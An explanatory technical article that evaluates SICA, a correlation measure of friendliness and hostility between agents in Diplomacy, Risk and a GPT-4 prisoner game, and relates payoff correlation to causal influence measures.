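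Weighting outcomes by how often the players' policies reach them partly answers Turner's objection that an outcome nobody would choose can control the measure. In his second game, with the bottom-left cell changed to (−10, 10), equal weights gave a correlation of −0.98, although both players do best by choosing Top and Right. The correlation is 0.33 if each player makes that choice 99 percent of the time, but −0.47 if each does so 95 percent of the time, when they reach the bad cell only once in 400 games. An extreme outcome can therefore still outweigh everything else when the agents make occasional mistakes. SICA also doesn't address Turner's complaint that a correlation is the same for both players.

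The correlation between agents' rewards can also differ from what a designer intended because of the agents' policies. *The Axiom of Consent* (2026) sets how strongly the agents' targets correlate in its experiments. It cautions that the correlation between their rewards need not match this setting, because the reward correlation also depends on which states the policies visit, among other factors.

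If an agent's utility never varies, SICA is undefined for every pair that includes that agent. Orner and colleagues list three ways this can happen. All actions may lead to the same outcome, so the agents have no real decision to make. The value function may be a set of simple rules that give the same score to slightly different positions. Or the policies and the environment may be deterministic, so every run is identical. Looking several turns ahead helps somewhat with the last two. An unwavering alliance can also make SICA undefined if it always produces the same result.

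### How to read the values

A positive value is supposed to mean that two agents are friendly, a negative value that they are hostile, and a value near zero that they are indifferent to each other. Orner and colleagues use "friendliness" and "animosity" informally, "with a slight compromise of rigor for clarity". More precisely, they intend SICA to explain both the agents' tendency to cooperate and the alignment of their interests. They add that friendliness or animosity "can stem either from the policies of the agents or from the environment state".

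Two agents' utilities may correlate negatively because their positions on the board put them in each other's way or because their policies favor attacking each other, and the correlation alone cannot separate these explanations. A researcher could separate them by changing the policies while keeping the state fixed, or the reverse. Describing the correlation as "friendliness" is also accurate only if the agents affect each other's utilities, since a third agent or a chance event could move both utilities together without either agent helping the other.

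In one example of how the team expects people to use SICA, Austria is choosing its orders in the board game Diplomacy, and SICA is strongly negative for Austria and Italy. The proposed orders help a Turkish fleet into Constantinople, which keeps Italy out, and also attack Venice. SBUE shows that these orders are bad for Italy and good for Turkey. A player who sees both results can tell that the plan hurts a rival that was already hostile.

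### Agreement with human players

The main test of SICA uses Diplomacy. Each of seven players controls a European power in the years before the First World War and tries to hold at least 18 of the map's supply centers. Each turn, all players order their armies and fleets simultaneously. A unit can move, or it can support another unit's attack or defense, including a rival's. The test uses "no-press" Diplomacy, in which players cannot send messages and can show their intentions only through their moves. DeepMind's neural networks supply the agents' policies and value estimates.

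Orner and colleagues randomly generated 30 boards, 10 at each of three levels of imbalance between the powers. Two people, a strong player and an intermediate one, imagined playing one of the powers on each board. They named its two most hostile and two most friendly rivals, and could leave the second place blank if unsure. The researchers then ranked the rivals by their SICA values and compared the rankings with the players' answers.

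They scored each ranking with MAP@K (mean average precision), which is higher when the rivals a person named rank nearer the top. Their results for random rankings fit this version of the score. If the person named one rival, the score is 1 divided by that rival's position. If the person named two, the score is the average of 1 divided by the higher-ranked rival's position and 2 divided by the lower-ranked rival's position. For example, named rivals in first and third place give (1 + 2/3)/2, or 0.83. The final figure is the average score over all boards.

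With six rivals, a perfect ranking scores 1, random rankings average 0.53, and the worst ranking, which puts both named rivals last, scores 0.27. The team reports slightly higher scores for random rankings, perhaps because some boards had fewer than six rivals left.

| Whose answers | Random ranking | Ranking by supply centers | SICA | Other person's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong player, enemies | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.85–0.87 |
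| Strong player, friends | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.71–0.74 |
| Intermediate player, enemies | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.81–0.83 |
| Intermediate player, friends | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.70–0.74 |

SICA beats a random ranking in every row. With 30 boards and six rivals, the average score of a random ranking has a standard error of about 0.04. Three of SICA's four advantages over random are several times larger than that. The fourth, for the strong player's choice of friends, is 0.08, about two standard errors.

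The comparison with supply centers is less favorable to SICA. Ranking the powers by how many centers they own requires no simulation, yet it scores 0.74 for the intermediate player's enemies, only 0.07 below SICA. SICA's biggest advantage over the count, 0.20, is for the same player's friends. This makes sense if people tend to see the strongest power as a threat but need to understand the position better to pick out an ally.

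SICA agrees more with the intermediate player than with the strong one, about both enemies and friends. The strong player's answers are also closer to the intermediate player's than to SICA's. If the strong player judges these positions better, this result counts against SICA. But the players were judging how people would behave, while SICA describes how these neural networks behave. The networks learned first by imitating others and then through self-play, and Diplomacy agents trained through self-play usually play differently from humans. The test assumes that the agents play like people, so when SICA and a player disagree, the test cannot show which is wrong about the agents.

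The test therefore measures agreement with human opinion and has no independent record of which agents were friends. Researchers could make one by letting the simulated games continue and counting how often each power supported or attacked each of the others. *SocialJax* (2025), a collection of test environments for agents that learn together, similarly counts cooperative acts because an agent's total reward does not fully capture its behavior. The acts are chosen for each environment, such as how often an agent collects coins of its own color and leaves the other agent's coins alone. Comparing SICA with counts like these would show whether a high correlation goes with helpful conduct, though someone would still have to decide which acts are helpful.

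### A smaller test in Risk

Orner and colleagues also tried SICA in a simplified, four-player version of the board game Risk, where they valued positions with a set of rules instead of a neural network. Players in Risk take turns. The team simulated play until every agent had acted, and they evaluated each state along the way, so that the utilities would vary and reflect the other agents' policies. One author then named the top enemy and the top friend on each of 12 boards. SICA scored 0.81 for enemies and 0.72 for friends, compared with 0.61 for a random ranking in both cases.

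Each board has only one correct answer, so these averages can be converted back into counts. Ranking three rivals at random gives an average of (1 + 1/2 + 1/3)/3, which is the 0.61 the team reports. If all three rivals were still in the game on every board and no values were tied, a score of 0.81 means that SICA ranked the named enemy first on 8 of the 12 boards, and a score of 0.72 means that it ranked the named friend first on 6 or 7. Random guessing would get 4 right on average, 8 or more about 2 percent of the time, and 6 or more about 18 percent of the time, so the result for friends could easily be luck. The person who chose the correct answers also had a stake in the method.

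### A game with known personalities

A game the team designed, Communicate Out of Prison, comes closest to providing a known answer. Three agents are suspects in a robbery. In each of four rounds, every agent sends a private message to one of the others. After the last round, all three announce at the same time whether each of the other two is innocent or guilty.

An accusation normally gives the accused agent ten years in prison. All three agents get five years if everyone declares everyone else innocent, and twenty if everyone accuses everyone else. But if two agents accuse the third and clear each other, the third agent's accusations do not count, so the two allies go free and the third gets twenty years. Each agent therefore wants to be one of the two allies.

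Orner and colleagues point out that if only the announcements matter, accusing both other agents is a dominant strategy, meaning an agent can never do better with another announcement. In that respect the game resembles the Prisoner's Dilemma. The messages sent before the announcements give the agents a chance to reach a better result.

GPT-4 played all three suspects, with instructions that gave each a personality. The con artist was selfish, manipulative and deceitful. The "simple person" was honest and trusted easily. The politician was rather selfish but honest when possible, preferred simple and nice people, and disliked manipulators. To check that GPT-4 stayed in character, two people read the messages from 20 games without seeing the names of the personalities or the final announcements. They matched agents to personalities correctly 85 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the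 reader and the personality.

This game had no ready-made value function, so the team estimated what a partial conversation was worth to each agent by having GPT-4 play the game to the end from that point repeatedly, with some randomness in its replies.

The team wrote the personalities so that the politician and the simple person would side against the con artist, and they expected SICA to show this alliance. They also expected more indifference when a second politician replaced the con artist. They report that the results supported both predictions and that all the correlations were statistically significant. The rules were the same in both versions, so the differences in results came from the agents' policies.

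The agents' announcements provide a check that uses no correlations. Over 40 games with the con artist, the politician accused only the con artist in 35 and the simple person did the same in 33. The con artist accused both of the others in 31 games. It received 660 years in prison altogether, while the politician received 140 and the simple person 120. With two politicians, the accusations were much more evenly spread. The simple person accused only one politician in 20 games and only the other in 17.

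This is better evidence than the human rankings, because the researchers set up the alliance themselves and the agents' behavior confirmed it. But the test is easy, since the politician's instructions practically name its ally and its enemy. A measure that missed this alliance would be of little use. Passing the test doesn't show that SICA can find a weak or temporary alliance between agents nobody designed to form one.

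The version with two politicians also shows a problem with reading zero as indifference, since indifferent agents in a three-player game like this can have clearly negative correlations. Suppose that in every game, two of the agents ally to send the third to prison for twenty years, and each agent is the victim in a third of the games. No agent favors either of the others, yet the correlation is −0.5 for every pair, because one agent's freedom often depends on another's conviction.

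### Does SICA improve decisions?

Orner and colleagues also tested whether their explanations help the people and agents who receive them. We can learn less about SICA itself from these tests, because participants always saw it together with SBUE.

For the study of Diplomacy, the team recruited 26 people who knew the rules and excluded 3 who failed knowledge or consistency checks. Participants saw two possible sets of orders, one with a higher expected utility against the automated agents. They rated how willing they were to choose each set before and after receiving an explanation. The explanation showed the moves the other powers would probably make, combined SICA with SBUE, or included the probable moves, SICA and SBUE together.

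After seeing SICA and SBUE, 65 percent of participants became more willing to choose the better orders and 9 percent became less willing. For the worse orders, 43 percent became less willing and none became more willing. Seeing the other powers' probable moves had similar effects. It made 57 percent more willing and 17 percent less willing to choose the better orders, and 52 percent less willing to choose the worse ones. Both kinds of explanation helped, and the study gives no strong evidence that one helped more than the other.

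SICA is meant specifically to help people tell friends from enemies, and the results there looked more promising. Participants rated how well they understood each strategy's effect on allies and enemies. Ratings rose for 5 of the 22 participants in this comparison (23 percent) after they saw the probable moves, for 8 (36 percent) after they saw SICA and SBUE, and for 9 (41 percent) after they saw everything. Only the last two increases were statistically significant. The team tested each explanation's effect separately and didn't test whether the effects differed from one another. The ratings also measure how well people felt they understood the game, which may differ from how well they actually understood it.

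The team also had human participants in Communicate Out of Prison compare two messages that an agent might send and rate the relative trustworthiness and friendliness of the other two agents. In one example the team showed, agent A had a SICA value of −0.484 with B and 0.484 with C, under the heading "Friendliness analysis". A person who then rated C as friendlier than B could have been just repeating the numbers. Orner and colleagues report in the published abstract that the methods were effective and useful for people in both games.

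Orner and colleagues gave GPT-4 a pair of messages for each of the three personalities and asked it, playing that personality, which one to send. They counted the message with the higher expected utility as the better one. GPT-4 chose the better message 47 percent of the time without an explanation and about 91 percent when the prompt included SICA and SBUE.

The full counts make the 47 percent look less like a considered choice. The team varied which message came first:

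| | Better message listed first | Better message listed second |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | chosen 141 times out of 150 | chosen 0 times out of 150 |
| SICA and SBUE | chosen 146 times out of 150 | chosen 129 times out of 150 |

Without an explanation, GPT-4 chose whichever message came first in 291 of 300 cases. The explanation nearly eliminated this bias. But it included SBUE, which states the expected utility of each message, and the researchers also used expected utility to decide which message was better. GPT-4 could therefore get the right answer by comparing two numbers and ignoring SICA. GPT-4 mentioned both SICA and SBUE in the quoted justification, but a model's account of its choice is weak evidence of what caused it.

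The 300 answers also come from only three pairs of messages, one for each personality, each repeated 100 times. The reported significance (p < 0.00001) therefore shows that the effect is reliable for these pairs, but not how it would vary with others. GPT-4 chose the better message with an explanation 82 times as the politician, 93 times as the con artist and all 100 times as the simple person, so the personality or the pair of messages clearly mattered.

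To test SICA's own contribution, researchers could give one group SBUE alone and another group SBUE with SICA, then have both groups make a decision in which knowing one's friends and enemies matters beyond knowing the expected utilities. Orner and colleagues name the lack of comparison with established methods as their main limitation, and explain that the subject is too little studied for a fair comparison. The team that developed SICA ran all of these evaluations, so an independent replication would be valuable.

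### Other uses of correlations between agents

SICA's developers say it resembles an earlier technique but that they arrived at it independently. In *Coordination Between Individual Agents in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2021) train agents using the Pearson, Spearman and Kendall correlations between them. The Kendall correlation is based on how often two quantities put pairs of observations in the same order. During training, their method drops messages between weakly correlated agents and builds a reward from the correlations. They report that it outperformed leading methods in four environments that mixed cooperation and competition.

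This use differs from explaining a game to a player. Correlation could help training without measuring friendliness, so better performance is only indirect evidence for SICA's interpretation. The choice of correlation is still relevant to SICA, because Orner and colleagues note that any measure of association could replace the Pearson correlation in their method. A rank correlation would reduce the influence of extreme outcomes like the one in Turner's altered game.

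*Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026) correlates the shaping rewards of each pair of agents, which are extra rewards that designers add to guide learning, across all the time steps of an episode. It calls the average over all pairs "incentive alignment". The paper interprets strongly positive values as a sign that the rewards encourage mutually reinforcing behavior, and values near zero or below as a possible sign that cooperation is breaking down. Because correlation doesn't measure how unequally the rewards are divided between the agents, the paper uses a separate measure for that.

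Incentive alignment uses the same formula as SICA, but it compares successive moments of a single episode, while SICA compares alternative outcomes from one state. Two agents that both collect most of their rewards near the end of the episode would score high, even if neither affected the other. Incentive alignment also averages over all pairs of agents, which hides alliances. If two agents have identical rewards and a third has exactly opposed ones, the three correlations are 1, −1 and −1, and their average is −0.33. SICA would report the three values separately, so a player could see who is allied with whom.

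## How causal influence enters a payoff correlation

A payoff correlation measures how closely agents' payoffs rise and fall together. By contrast, agent i causally influences agent j if changing i's action, and letting everything else proceed as usual, changes j's payoff. When two players choose independently, simple algebra relates the two and explains why the correlation can be zero even when the agents help each other a great deal.

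### Splitting each payoff

Suppose player 1 chooses action a, player 2 chooses action b, and their payoffs are X and Y. Player 1's payoff can differ from its average, x̄, because of player 1's own choice (*reflexive control*), player 2's choice (*fate control*), or how the two choices combine (*behavior control*). Kelley and Thibaut named these effects, which underlie the index of correspondence, and, as Borden explains, separated them with a procedure adapted from the analysis of variance.

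The *own effect* of action a is player 1's average payoff when taking a, minus x̄. Its *cross effect* is player 2's average payoff when player 1 takes a, minus ȳ. The *joint effect* is whatever remains after adding up the separate effects of both choices:

X = x̄ + own₁(a) + cross₂(b) + joint₁(a, b)

Y = ȳ + cross₁(a) + own₂(b) + joint₂(a, b)

The subscripts on "own" and "cross" show whose action has the effect, and those on "joint" show whose payoff it changes.

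To get the covariance, we multiply the two players' deviations from their averages and take the mean. Every effect averages zero and the players choose independently, so an effect that depends only on a and one that depends only on b have a mean product of zero. The joint effects average zero for each fixed action of either player, so their products with the separate effects vanish too. Three terms survive:

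Cov(X, Y) = E[own₁ · cross₁] + E[own₂ · cross₂] + E[joint₁ · joint₂]

Each player contributes what its choice does to itself multiplied by what the same choice does to the other.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with equal weights, every player averages 2.25. A cooperator averages 1.5, so the own effect of cooperating is −0.75. The other player averages 4 when facing a cooperator, so the cross effect is +1.75. Defecting has the opposite effects, +0.75 and −1.75, so the product of the own and cross effects is the same. The joint effect is either 0.25 or −0.25 and always has the same sign for both players, so the product of their joint effects is 0.0625. The covariance is 2 × (−0.75 × 1.75) + 0.0625 = −2.5625. Dividing by the variance of 3.6875 gives the game harmony of −0.69.

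| Game | Own effect of cooperating | Cross effect of cooperating | Both players' own × cross | Joint term | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | −0.75 | 1.75 | −2.625 | 0.0625 | −2.5625 |
| Stag Hunt | −0.5 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Chicken | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The Stag Hunt scores zero because two large terms happen to cancel. Hunting lowers a player's own average payoff when the partner hunts only half the time, but it raises the partner's payoff, which reduces the covariance by 1. Both players also do better when their choices match, which increases the covariance by 1. In Chicken, swerving helps the other driver more than hunting helps a partner in the Stag Hunt, but it doesn't change the swerving driver's own average payoff, so this help adds nothing to the covariance.

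The separate terms also show differences between the players that a single correlation hides. In Borden's apartment example, his cleaning lowers his own satisfaction by 5 points on average and raises hers by 5.5. Her cleaning raises her own by 4.5 and his by 9. Halving these differences gives deviations from the average, so his choice contributes −2.5 × 2.75, or about −6.9, to the covariance, and hers contributes 2.25 × 4.5, or about 10.1. There is no joint term, because his ratings have no joint effect. The covariance is only 3.25 because the negative contribution from his choice, which helps her at his expense, offsets most of the positive contribution from hers, which benefits them both.

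### What the sign depends on

The weights change with other policies. If player 1 cooperates with probability p, its own-times-cross term is p(1 − p) times the full change in its own payoff from cooperating instead of defecting, times the full change in the other player's payoff. Both changes depend on how often the other player cooperates.

This explains why the correlation in Chicken changed sign as the drivers swerved more often. If the other driver swerves 10 percent of the time, swerving raises a driver's own expected payoff by 0.8 and the other's by 3.8. If the other swerves 90 percent of the time, swerving lowers a driver's own expected payoff by 0.8 but still raises the other's by 2.2.

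The product is also the same whichever action we start from. Against a player who cooperates half the time in the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating instead of defecting lowers a player's own payoff by 1.5 points and raises the other player's by 3.5. Defecting instead of cooperating reverses both signs, which leaves the product unchanged. A negative term therefore means that the choice moves the two players' payoffs in opposite directions. It doesn't show which action the agent usually chooses, so a habitual cooperator and a habitual defector can both have payoffs that correlate negatively with their partners'.

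Research on training agents uses a similar product. In *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment*, Kim and Sycara (2025) compare two gradients, one for an agent's own return and one for the average return of all agents. Each *gradient* is the direction in which a small change to the agent's policy would most increase that return. Kim and Sycara define a conflict as a negative inner product between the two gradients, which means that a small step along the gradient for one return reduces the other return.

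If the policy has a single parameter, the probability of cooperating, the agent's own gradient in the evenly played Prisoner's Dilemma is −1.5 and the other player's is 3.5. The average gradient is 1, and its product with the agent's own gradient is −1.5, so there is a conflict. If cooperating gave the other player only 1 point, the own effect times the cross effect would still be negative, but the average gradient would be −0.25 and there would be no conflict. Under Kim and Sycara's definition, therefore, a conflict exists only if the other agents stand to lose more than the agent gains, and comparing these amounts requires a common unit for their payoffs. Unlike a correlation, the definition can be applied to each agent separately.

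### Influence without correlation

Suppose one agent, the gatekeeper, controls a gate that another agent, the traveler, needs to pass through. Opening the gate gives the traveler 4 points and does not change the gatekeeper's payoff. The gatekeeper opens it half the time, and its own payoff varies for unrelated reasons. The gatekeeper's action has a large effect on the traveler's payoff (the cross effect) but none on its own (the own effect), so the correlation between the two payoffs is zero.

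An agent's influence also disappears from the correlation if the agent never varies its conduct. If the gatekeeper always opens the gate, p(1 − p) is zero, and its help would add nothing to the covariance even if opening the gate lowered or raised its own payoff. The gatekeeper still raises the traveler's average payoff, but the correlation doesn't show this because it is calculated only from deviations from the average.

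Influences can also cancel out, as they do in the Stag Hunt and nearly do in the apartment. The gatekeeper's effect on the traveler is simple and entirely consistent, yet the correlation is zero. This case doesn't fit the suggestion by Orner and colleagues that a SICA value near zero may come from inconsistent effects of one agent's actions on another, ranging from indifference to complex, nonlinear patterns.

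### Correlation without influence

Now suppose two farming agents work neighboring valleys and cannot affect each other. Each agent's payoff is the sum of shared weather, with a variance of 4, and private luck, with a variance of 1. The payoffs have a covariance of 4 and a variance of 5 each, so their correlation is 4/5 = 0.8.

The *law of total covariance* separates a shared cause like this from everything else. For any variable Z, such as the weather,

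Cov(X, Y) = E[ Cov(X, Y | Z) ] + Cov( E[X | Z], E[Y | Z] )

The first term is the average covariance between the two agents' payoffs among outcomes with the same weather. The second is the covariance between their average payoffs as the weather changes. For the farmers, the first term is 0 and the second is 4, so the weather accounts for the whole correlation.

Another agent can correlate the farmers' payoffs just as the weather does. If a raider attacks both valleys in half of all runs and takes 4 points from each farmer, the losses also have a variance of 4. If private luck varies as before and the weather is constant, the correlation is again 0.8. Their common enemy might give the farmers a reason to become allies, but neither has helped the other.

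Coordinated choices can also make payoffs correlate. The three-term formula assumes that the players choose independently. Without that assumption, it must also include the products that independence eliminated, such as player 1's own effect times player 2's own effect. Two agents that follow the same signal can therefore have correlated payoffs even if neither agent's action affects the other's payoff. When their actions do affect each other's payoffs, the effect of coordination can outweigh the own-times-cross terms, as it does when both players in a Prisoner's Dilemma always make the same choice.

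### What SICA's causal condition requires

Orner and colleagues read SICA as friendliness only if one agent's actions can influence the other's payoff. This excludes the two farmers. It would also exclude two powers at opposite ends of a board if neither can reach the other's territory or affect it indirectly.

But the condition concerns whether agents can affect each other's payoffs, and that ability may contribute nothing to the correlation. For example, using the payoffs in the team's own game, Communicate Out of Prison, suppose agents A and B always declare everyone innocent, while C sometimes clears them both and sometimes accuses them both. When C clears them, A and B each get five years in prison. When C accuses them, they each get ten and C goes free. The correlation between A's and B's payoffs is +1, and all of the variation comes from C. The condition still holds, because either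 A or B could send the other to prison with an accusation.

In a seven-player game such as Diplomacy, this problem is hard to avoid. If seven powers choose their orders independently for one turn, the covariance between Austria's and Italy's utilities is a sum of 127 terms, one for each power and each combination of powers. Thirty-one of these terms involve neither Austria nor Italy. Most of them may be tiny, and a researcher with the simulator can check by holding the other five powers' orders fixed, redrawing only Austria's and Italy's, computing the covariance, and averaging the results over many sets of fixed orders. By the law of total covariance, this removes the part of the covariance that the other powers' orders cause by themselves.

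Holding a cause fixed is safe only if Austria and Italy don't affect it during the run. Over several turns the other powers respond to what Austria and Italy do, so holding the other powers' later orders fixed would also remove part of the influence that the researcher wants to measure.

The condition has two further gaps. First, it covers only influence from i to j, whereas a correlation is the same in both directions. In Turner's game where only the first player could change the other's payoff, the condition holds for one ordering of the pair and fails for the other. Second, even if the whole correlation comes from the two agents' effects on each other, its sign depends on how much payoff an agent loses by helping. Requiring the whole correlation to come from these effects would remove false friendships and false enmities due to third parties, but a generous agent could still look hostile.

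### Fixing one action and reading everyone's payoff

A more direct approach, used by SBUE, is to fix one agent's action and see how it affects every agent's utility. The researcher simulates the next turn many times from the same state, with the other agents following their policies, and averages each agent's utility over the runs. Because the researcher sets the action, it cannot be a response to a hidden circumstance that also affects the payoffs.

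Orner and colleagues tried SBUE on two messages they wrote for the politician to send to the simple person in Communicate Out of Prison, one friendly and one extremely hostile. The utilities are expected years in prison, with a minus sign:

| Message | Con artist | Simple person | Politician (sender) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly | −17 | −2 | −5 |
| Hostile | 0 | −18 | −14 |
| Friendly minus hostile | −17 | 16 | 9 |

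The bottom row shows that sending the friendly message instead of the hostile one saves the politician 9 years and the simple person 16, but adds 17 for the con artist. A single row of SBUE values would not show this, because −5 is good or bad only in comparison with another value.

These differences also show how influence affects a correlation. If the politician sent each message half the time, this choice would add 4.5 × 8 = 36 to the covariance between its payoff and the simple person's, and 4.5 × (−8.5) = −38.25 to the covariance between its payoff and the con artist's. It would also add 8 × (−8.5) = −68 to the covariance between the simple person's and the con artist's payoffs, which is the largest contribution in magnitude even though neither of them made the choice.

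When the team later offered GPT-4 the same two messages, it always chose the friendly one. A choice that never varies contributes nothing to a correlation, so SBUE can detect a large effect here that SICA would miss. But the politician might never send the hostile message. In that case, SBUE measures what the agent could do to the others, and someone still has to decide whether the hostile message is a fair comparison.

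For games over time, Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024), in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, define a similar quantity for single actions, called *value influence*. They adapted it from a measure in *Influence-Based Multi-Agent Exploration* (2019), which also has a version that covers only the other agent's immediate reward. In words, the value influence of agent i on agent j is j's expected return after the actions everyone took, minus j's expected return with i's action averaged over i's policy:

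VI(i → j) = Qⱼ(s, a) − Σ πᵢ(a′ᵢ) · Qⱼ(s, a with a′ᵢ in place of aᵢ)

Here Qⱼ is agent j's expected return from state s when the agents take the joint action a, πᵢ is agent i's policy, and the sum runs over all the actions a′ᵢ that agent i could take.

In the evenly played Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating with a cooperator gives that player 3 instead of an average of 1.5, so the value influence is 1.5. Cooperating with a defector gives that player 5 instead of an average of 3, so the value influence is 2. The cross effect is the mean of the two, 1.75. If i and j are the same agent, the same formula gives the own effect, which Zhou and colleagues point out is already a standard tool for crediting individual agents in a team. The two values therefore extend own and cross effects to stochastic games, provided the estimates of expected return are accurate.

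### Influence on what others do

Some researchers measure how much an agent changes other agents' actions instead of their payoffs. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave agents an extra reward for this kind of influence. An agent k considers the action it took and other actions it could have taken, and works out how each would change the probabilities of agent j's next action. Its influence reward is

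cₖ = Σⱼ D_KL[ p(aⱼ | aₖ, sⱼ) ‖ p(aⱼ | sⱼ) ]

The first distribution is j's policy given what k did, where sⱼ is what j can observe. The second is j's policy averaged over everything k might have done. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, D_KL, measures how far the first distribution is from the second. It is the average, over j's actions, of the logarithm of the ratio of the first probability to the second, weighted by the first distribution. It is zero if k's action makes no difference to j, and positive otherwise.

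Suppose k turns either north or south with equal probability. After k turns north, j goes left 90 percent of the time, and after k turns south, 10 percent of the time. On average j goes left half the time, so either action by k has an influence of 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. If food is on the left and a trap is on the right, turning north greatly helps j and turning south greatly harms it, but both actions earn k the same influence reward.

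In expectation, this reward equals the *mutual information* between the agents' actions, a measure of how much knowing one action reduces uncertainty about the other. In the basic version, the causal influence runs from k to j because j can see k's action before choosing and k cannot see j's. Mutual information computed from a record of two agents' actions would not show which agent influenced the other, or whether both responded to a third agent.

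Jaques and colleagues tested the influence reward in two games where agents collect apples. In Cleanup, apples grow only if someone cleans up waste, and in Harvest, agents share a limited supply. Agents trained with the influence reward collected significantly more apples in total than standard agents in both games. In one Cleanup run, an influencer moved only when it was going after an apple, so the others could tell from its movements when apples were available outside their view.

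This is good evidence that rewarding influence can lead to cooperation, but it doesn't make influence a measure of cooperation. Jaques and colleagues warn that an agent may influence another in a non-cooperative way. They argue that messages avoid this problem because a listener trained only on rewards from the game can ignore a message, and will learn to respond only if the message helps it earn reward. This argument depends on how the listener was trained. In Communicate Out of Prison, GPT-4 played the listener without having learned from the game's payoffs, and the hostile message raised the simple person's expected sentence from 2 years to 18.

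Including the other agent's reward is one way to restore the missing sign. *PIMAEX* (2025) combines three terms in one training reward: influence on another agent's actions, that influence multiplied by the other agent's reward, and influence on the other agent's expected long-term value. Multiplying influence by reward does not measure the cross effect, however. If k persuades j to take a worse path and j finds an apple there anyway, the product is positive, although j would have found more apples without k's advice. The third term comes closer because it compares j's expected long-term value with and without k's influence.

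A newer measure, the Intended Cooperation Value, does not use rewards. Selmonaj, Štrupl and colleagues (2025) designed it in *Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* to credit helpful actions when researchers have access only to the agents' policies. It is based on the idea that a helpful action often makes a teammate more certain about what to do next. In their example, one agent steps on a key that unlocks a path to the goal, and its partner, who was more likely to take another route, now strongly prefers the open path.

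The method measures uncertainty by *entropy*, which is highest when all actions are equally likely and zero when one action is certain. If the partner goes from a 60/40 choice to a 90/10 choice, its entropy falls from 0.67 to 0.33. Because the agents choose their actions at the same time, the method separates their effects by carrying out the actions one by one. After each action, it recalculates the policies of the agents that have yet to move and credits the change to the agent that has just moved. It then averages the results over different orders and all time steps. A second version credits actions that bring agents' preferences closer together, which it checks by swapping the agents' positions and comparing what they would do.

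Selmonaj and colleagues report that the method identifies behavior that benefits a team in cooperative and competitive tasks, sometimes because it makes teammates more certain and sometimes because it preserves their flexibility. Having to interpret the results in both ways is a reason for caution in mixed-motive games. Greater certainty is plausible evidence of help among known teammates, but a robber with a gun also makes a victim very certain about what to do next. When we don't already know whether the agents are cooperating, greater certainty shows only that one has changed the other's behavior, and we need the payoffs to tell help from coercion.

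### Randomizing one agent's action

To measure help and harm directly, a researcher can run an experiment on one agent at a time:

1. Choose a state and two actions for agent i, and write down in advance why these two are worth comparing.
2. Restore the state at the start of each run and pick one of the two actions at random.
3. Let the other agents follow their policies and let the game continue for a fixed number of turns.
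4. Record the rewards of every agent.
5. Subtract the averages under one action from the averages under the other. The difference for i is the own effect, and the difference for j is the cross effect of i on j.
6. Repeat the procedure with agent j's action.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, with an opponent who cooperates half the time, cooperating would lower the agent's own payoff by about 1.5 (the own effect) and raise the opponent's by about 3.5 (the cross effect). With 100 runs for each action, the standard errors would be about 0.25 and 0.11, so both effects would be clearly distinguishable from zero. Reporting the two effects separately would show that an agent who cooperates gives up some of its own payoff to help its opponent, which the correlation of −0.69 for the same game would not show.

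In records of ordinary play, attacks can look more harmful than they are. Suppose an agent attacks mainly when its neighbor is already losing. The neighbor's payoffs will be low after attacks even if the attacks do little damage. Randomizing the agent's actions also prevents this mistake, because a coin flip doesn't depend on the neighbor's situation.

The number of turns can change the result. Suppose two agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly, and each starts by cooperating and then copies the other's last move. If the experimenter makes one of them defect on the first turn, that agent gains 2 points and the other loses 3. On the second turn, the other agent retaliates while the first returns to cooperating. Each then has 5 points in total instead of the 6 they would have had, so the defection that looked like exploitation after one turn has harmed both agents after two.

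*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic et al., 2024) separates such reactions from other effects. It splits the total effect of changing one action into a part that passes through all the agents' later actions and a part that passes through the state of the environment. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the defection itself changes the defector's payoff by +2, and the later change in both agents' actions changes it by −3, for a total of −1. For the victim, the two parts are −3 and +2.

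In the medical example, a clinician and an AI assistant treat a simulated patient with sepsis. In one failed case, a different decision by the clinician at one step would have given an estimated 82 percent chance of success. About 46 percent of that effect comes from how the clinician and the AI would have acted afterwards, and the rest from the change in the patient's condition.

Triantafyllou and colleagues ask what would have happened in a particular case, which is harder than estimating an average effect. Different causal models can fit the same observations but give different answers to this question, so answering it requires an additional assumption about how chance affects the outcome. The randomized experiment doesn't need this assumption because it compares averages over many runs.

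Testing for influence by changing one agent's action can also miss influence that agents have only as a group. *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps* (2026) studies how agents restrict each other's available moves. An agent has *solo influence* if it restricts another agent by itself. A group has *coupled influence* if its members restrict another agent together but none of them does so alone, as when two parked cars block a lane that either one would leave open. An agent has *mediated influence* if it has no effect alone but adds to the restriction that a group already imposes.

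If the second parked car is hardly ever there, an experiment that moves only the first car will find almost no effect. Randomizing the actions of both at once and comparing all four combinations reveals their joint effect as well as their separate ones. The number of combinations doubles with every agent added, reaching 128 for seven powers with two actions each, so researchers have to choose which groups to test. SICA may help them choose, because a strong correlation between two agents' payoffs, combined with weak effects on each other, suggests that some other agent or group of agents is responsible.

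## Statistical conditions for trusting the number

Researchers can use SICA to find the right group of agents only if the correlation is statistically sound. Several things can distort it, starting with the number of players.

### More players raise the lower limit

Two players' payoffs can have a correlation of −1, but in a game with three players, at least one pair must have a higher correlation. If A's payoff always moves against B's and against C's, then B's and C's payoffs must move together. In general, the average of all the pairwise correlations among n players is at least −1/(n − 1).

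To prove this, divide each player's payoffs by their standard deviation. The correlations stay the same, and every payoff now has a variance of 1, so each pair's covariance equals its correlation. The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus twice the covariance of every pair. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so if r̄ is the average correlation and Z₁ to Zₙ are the rescaled payoffs,

Var(Z₁ + … + Zₙ) = n + n(n − 1) · r̄

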